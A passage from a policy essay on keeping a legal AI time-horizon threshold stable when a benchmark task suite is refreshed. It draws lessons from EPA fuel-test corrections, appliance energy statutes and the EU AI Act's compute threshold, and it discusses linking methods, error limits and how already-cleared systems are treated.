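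One car, an Acura, lost noticeably more fuel economy than the others on the highway test. EPA ran extra tests, found that the engine was unexpectedly sensitive to the fuel's octane rating, and left the car out. The other ten emitted between 1.06% and 2.48% more CO2 on the old fuel than on the new one, an average of 1.66%. EPA therefore proposed multiplying results on the new fuel by 1.0166. The spread among the ten cars implies a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, so the correction is small but well measured.

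EPA's adjustment for the new fuel would still have been wrong for individual models. A Ford F-150 would have come out about 2 grams per mile above its old-fuel result, and one of the two Chevrolet Malibus about 2 grams below. EPA accepted this because the CO2 standards apply to a manufacturer's fleet average, where such errors largely cancel. A time-horizon threshold applies to each AI system separately, so an adjustment that is right on average can still put a particular system on the wrong side. EPA also left out hybrids, even though they burn the same gasoline, because the state of their batteries would have added noise.

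The main objection concerned what the correction was meant to preserve. A car emits less CO2 on the new fuel, so if the standard limits tailpipe emissions, there is nothing to correct. EPA took the standard to be about vehicle efficiency, but invited comments on making no adjustment. Illinois Corn (2020), which represents growers of the crop used to make most American ethanol, argued that the factor would "artificially distort" emissions and violate the Clean Air Act. The same dispute would arise over a horizon law that didn't specify what has to stay constant when the suite changes.

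Congress required by statute that fuel economy test procedures give results comparable to those of 1975. The current regulations, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Fuel economy and CO2 emission calculations*, do this by recording the properties of a 1975 base fuel, including its density and its energy content of 43.047 megajoules per kilogram. A formula adjusts each result for the difference between the laboratory's fuel and the recorded properties, so laboratories don't need to store 1975 gasoline. The formula uses a sensitivity factor, the percentage change in fuel economy for each 1% change in the fuel's energy content. The factor was 0.6 for the old test fuel, so a fuel with 10% less energy would cut fuel economy by 6%. It is 0.81 for the new fuel, because the old factor left results on the new fuel slightly too low for nearly every vehicle.

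The transition has been slow. The 2014 rule required manufacturers to use the new fuel for CO2 and fuel-economy tests from model year 2020, and the 2020 proposal would have completed the change by 2025. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interim provisions* now keep the old fuel as the standard for fuel economy through model year 2026, allow the new fuel as an option, and let manufacturers reuse earlier old-fuel data until 2029. Meanwhile, the CO2 correction has lost most of its purpose because EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), which took effect on 20 April, concluded that the agency has no authority to set the vehicle standards the correction was meant to serve. In February 2026, before the latest amendments, the Code still used the 1.0166 multiplier for fuel-economy labels.

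### Four ways to define the line

A legislature could keep the threshold in hours and convert every new result to the original scale, as the EU did with NEDC values until 2020. The number in the statute then never changes, and decisions from different years are comparable. But the official result differs from the one a developer gets by running the current suite, so the developer may distrust the conversion. It may also object, as the corn growers did, that the law regulates an adjusted figure instead of a measurement.

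Alternatively, the regulator could restate the line for each version, as the energy statute does. With the same link, both methods give the same decisions. In the example with six anchors, the system scores 1.45 on the new scale. The regulator can add the link constant of 0.50 to the score and compare 1.95 with the line of 2.0, or subtract 0.50 from the line and compare 1.45 with 1.5. A restated line lets developers read their results directly. But if the line appears in hours, each refresh visibly changes a politically sensitive number. A rise from two hours to two hours 25 minutes would look like deregulation even if the limit were equally strict, and lobbyists would have a new number to dispute every few months.

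A third possibility is to define the line by a frozen reference system, so that any more capable system needs a licence. This definition needs no human times, and comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise than single horizons. But it builds the strengths and weaknesses of one system into the law. If a regulator had kept a two-hour line at a fixed ratio to one system's horizon when METR changed its suite in January, the line on the new suite would have been 2 hours 9 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reference, and 3 hours 6 minutes with GPT-5, whose horizon rose by 55%. Eventually the reference would also fail nearly all the tasks in a new version, and comparisons with it would provide little information. A better frozen reference would follow the example of the 1975 fuel. The law can fix recorded numbers, in this case the difficulties of the original tasks and the conversion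 from difficulty to hours, and let the regulator replace the systems it uses to relate new tasks to those numbers.

The regulator could also run both versions for a period. It needs an overlap run anyway to estimate the link, and developers would get time to adapt. But if both versions serve as the legal test, they can give opposite answers. A developer allowed to choose between them will choose the lower result, which gives it a similar advantage to keeping the best of several tests.

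The figures for o3 show how much the choice matters. A regulator shouldn't estimate a link from the system it is judging, so the conversion here uses the other four 2025 systems in METR's table, whose horizons rose 21% on average.

| Definition of a two-hour line | Comparison on the new suite | Does o3 need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours on the current version, with no link | 121 minutes against 120 | Yes |
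| Two hours, with results converted to the old scale | 100 minutes against 120 | No |
| Line restated for the new version | 121 minutes against 145 | No |
| Fixed ratio to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 121 minutes against 129 | No |
| Fixed ratio to GPT-5 | 121 minutes against 186 | No |
| Both versions count, and either can trigger the duty | 94 and 121 minutes against 120 | Yes |

o3 exceeds the limit only under the definitions without a link, and by just one minute. It is probably best for the statute to state the limit in hours on the original scale and for the regulator to publish the equivalent limit for each new version, so that developers can check their own results. Reference systems and the overlap period would then provide evidence for the link without defining the legal limit.

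### Rules to fix before a refresh

The rules can sit at three levels, depending on how often they need to change.

| Legal instrument | What it fixes | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | The line in hours, the success rate, the conversion from difficulty to hours, the duty to link, the treatment of past decisions | The legislature |
| Regulation | The linking method, the anchor-removal rule, the guard band, the limit on link error, the fallback | The regulator after public consultation, for future refreshes only |
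| Public notice | The link constant and link error for each version, with the equivalent line | The regulator, by applying the regulation |

If new methods apply only to future refreshes, the regulator can make repairs like the EU's without changing results it has already issued. Developers also get one chance to challenge a method, when the regulator adopts it. After that, they can dispute a link constant only by showing that the regulator departed from its own rules.

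The regulation also has to settle small details such as rounding. The US fuel-economy rules specify how to round each input and require the result to be rounded to the nearest tenth of a mile per gallon. In the anchor example, a system with an ability of 1.95 is below the line of 2.0, but it would be exactly on the line if the regulation rounded abilities to one decimal place, with halves rounded up.

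The regulator should publish the link error with every constant, and the regulation should set a maximum error above which a link is rejected. A reasonable limit is 0.10 logits, or about 15% of a horizon in the example. An error of that size adds little to the uncertainty from each system's own test. In the example, the link error is well below the limit with the five remaining anchors and right at the limit when the drifted sixth anchor is included.

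The link error can be small even if the regulator used the wrong kind of conversion. The regulator should therefore also convert the legal line both with a single constant and with a constant plus a change of unit, and reject the link if the two results differ by more than the same 15%. METR's January revision would have passed this test for a two-hour line, where the two conversions nearly agreed, and failed it for a five-hour line, where they differed by 25%. A link can thus be good enough for one legal duty but not for another that begins at a longer horizon.

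A second team should derive the link constant from the raw passes and failures before the new version takes effect. It needs to write its own code, because rerunning the regulator's program would reproduce any error in it. The unintended penalty in METR's fit and the programming error behind New York's summer-school list were both errors of this kind. The regulator can give outside statisticians the results without the tasks, because the calculation requires only a record of which systems passed which numbered tasks. EPA published its test results in a peer-reviewed report in January 2018, more than two years before it proposed the correction based on them.

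If the link fails these checks, the old version should stay in force for a limited time, perhaps six months, while the regulator collects more data. Saturation matters less here because a regulator can conclude that a system is over a 16-hour line if it passes nearly every task of 16 to 30 hours, even without knowing its exact horizon. The old version works badly for systems close to the line, and for those the regulator could add runs on stored reference systems whose standing is known.

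The old version may be unusable, for example because its tasks have leaked. The energy statute lets the Secretary go without a test procedure if no adequate one can be developed, provided the Secretary publishes the reasons. Under a law that bans systems above the line, having no test would amount to either no ban or a ban on everything near the frontier. The legislature should choose between these in advance, because a regulator choosing in the middle of a failed refresh would be under pressure from every company waiting for a decision.

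A bill in a February report from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) would require the Energy Department, when a product's test procedure needs changing, to publish the new procedure before setting a new standard for that product. An equivalent rule for AI would give a suite version no legal effect until its link constant, link error and recalculation are public.

The appliance model fits worst on timing. Its comment periods last between 60 and 270 days, and manufacturers have 180 days after a new procedure to stop making claims based on the old one, with a possible extension of another 180. If horizons double every four months, the frontier horizon nearly triples in 180 days and doubles 21 times in the seven years allowed between reviews. A regulator can consult at length on its linking method, which should last for several refreshes. Each new version should then need only a short period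 for checking the calculation, with the new tasks kept secret throughout.

### Systems cleared under the old version

Suppose that a regulator tested o3 on the old suite, measured a time horizon of 94 minutes against a two-hour threshold, and ruled that o3 needed no licence. The regulator then changes the suite and measures o3 at 121 minutes. It could leave the decision alone, reopen it based on the new figure, or retest every cleared system whenever the suite changes.

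Reopening the case because 121 is more than 120 would be a mistake. If METR's intervals are 95% intervals, o3 had a 22% chance of being over the threshold on the old measurement. The new figure seems to raise that chance to 51%, but after conversion to the old scale, with the link error included, it is about 25%. The second measurement therefore adds almost no evidence that o3 is over the threshold, and a developer that lost its clearance would lose it because of the regulator's choice of tasks.

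Retesting is less rigorous than it looks, because it gives a system that is really under the line repeated chances of failing. Suppose o3's true horizon were 100 minutes on the old scale and the regulator used no guard band. Each retest would have roughly a 25% chance of putting it over the line, and four independent retests would have a 68% chance of producing at least one wrong result. The real figure would be lower because successive suites share tasks, which makes their errors correlated, but a rule that acted on the latest result alone would still revoke many licences and clearances by chance. Retesting is also impossible for old systems that developers have withdrawn.

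The energy statute protects existing models permanently, which gives manufacturers certainty. This is sensible for dehumidifiers because the worst outcome is some wasted electricity and a dehumidifier model performs much the same when sold as when tested. But an AI system's horizon can rise after clearance if someone gives it a better scaffold or trains it further. Protection should therefore cover only the exact model and software that the regulator tested, with a new test after any substantial modification.

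For an unmodified system, the regulator could reopen a clearance only if new evidence shows with 95% confidence that the system is over the line. If the uncertainty were the same as for o3, that would take a result of about 3 hours 45 minutes on the new suite, where the equivalent line is 2 hours 25 minutes. A system that measured three and a half hours would therefore keep its clearance despite a roughly 91% chance of being over the line. A legislature that regards the line as a safety limit might find that unacceptable. It could let the regulator order further tests, at public expense, for any cleared system whose linked result is over the line, and combine all the results before deciding, which would give a better measurement than a single retest.

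Protection also gives developers a reason to submit systems just before the old version expires if they expect the new one to be less favourable. The regulator can test every system submitted during the overlap period on both versions and combine the linked results, so that the submission date makes little difference.

The law should treat errors separately. After a correction like METR's in March 2026, a regulator would find that it had wrongly required some licences. It should recalculate those cases without waiting for an appeal, because it holds the records and many developers won't know that they are affected. If a correction instead reveals that a cleared system was over the threshold all along, the duty should apply from the date of the new decision. A developer that relied on an official clearance shouldn't face penalties for the months before that date, although under a ban the regulator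 might have to stop the system's use at once.

### Powers to move the threshold

Existing AI laws give officials some power to change a threshold, but mostly for reasons other than a change in the task suite. The EU AI Act's *Article 51* (2024) presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. It requires the European Commission to amend that figure when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission makes the change through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

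The energy statute requires any adjustment to keep the standard equally strict. Article 51 has no such constraint, and its reasons for changing the threshold can support either lowering or raising it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold if the aim is to catch a fixed level of capability. But large training runs are also spreading, so the threshold may need to rise if the aim is to catch only the leading models. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a mechanism for rebutting the classification.

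The Commission has been slow to use this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that an internal list of priorities included a review of the compute threshold. By April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines, clarified how to apply the Act and added some requirements, according to the law firm COBALT. As of early October, the compute threshold still appears to be 10^25.

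In the United States, Executive Order 14110 let the Secretary of Commerce define and regularly update the technical conditions for reporting. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act instead has a state department recommend changes to the act's definitions every year from 2027, and leaves it to the legislature to make them.

These powers cover compute thresholds, and none would be enough for a horizon law, because a compute count doesn't depend on a task suite that someone has to replace. An agency with only a broad power like Article 51's could leave the limit unadjusted through several refreshes, so that it became stricter or looser without anyone deciding to change it. The law would need to require the agency to link the old and new suites at every refresh, with no discretion over whether to adjust the limit. Any power to deliberately make the limit stricter or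 looser should be separate, with its own consultation and a vote or veto for the legislature.

The regulator should also change the suite and the policy at different times. If it refreshed the suite and raised the threshold from 16 hours to 20 on the same day, neither a developer that newly fell outside the law nor a court could tell whether the link or the policy was responsible. The regulator should change the policy only after it has published the new version's link and the independent team has confirmed it.
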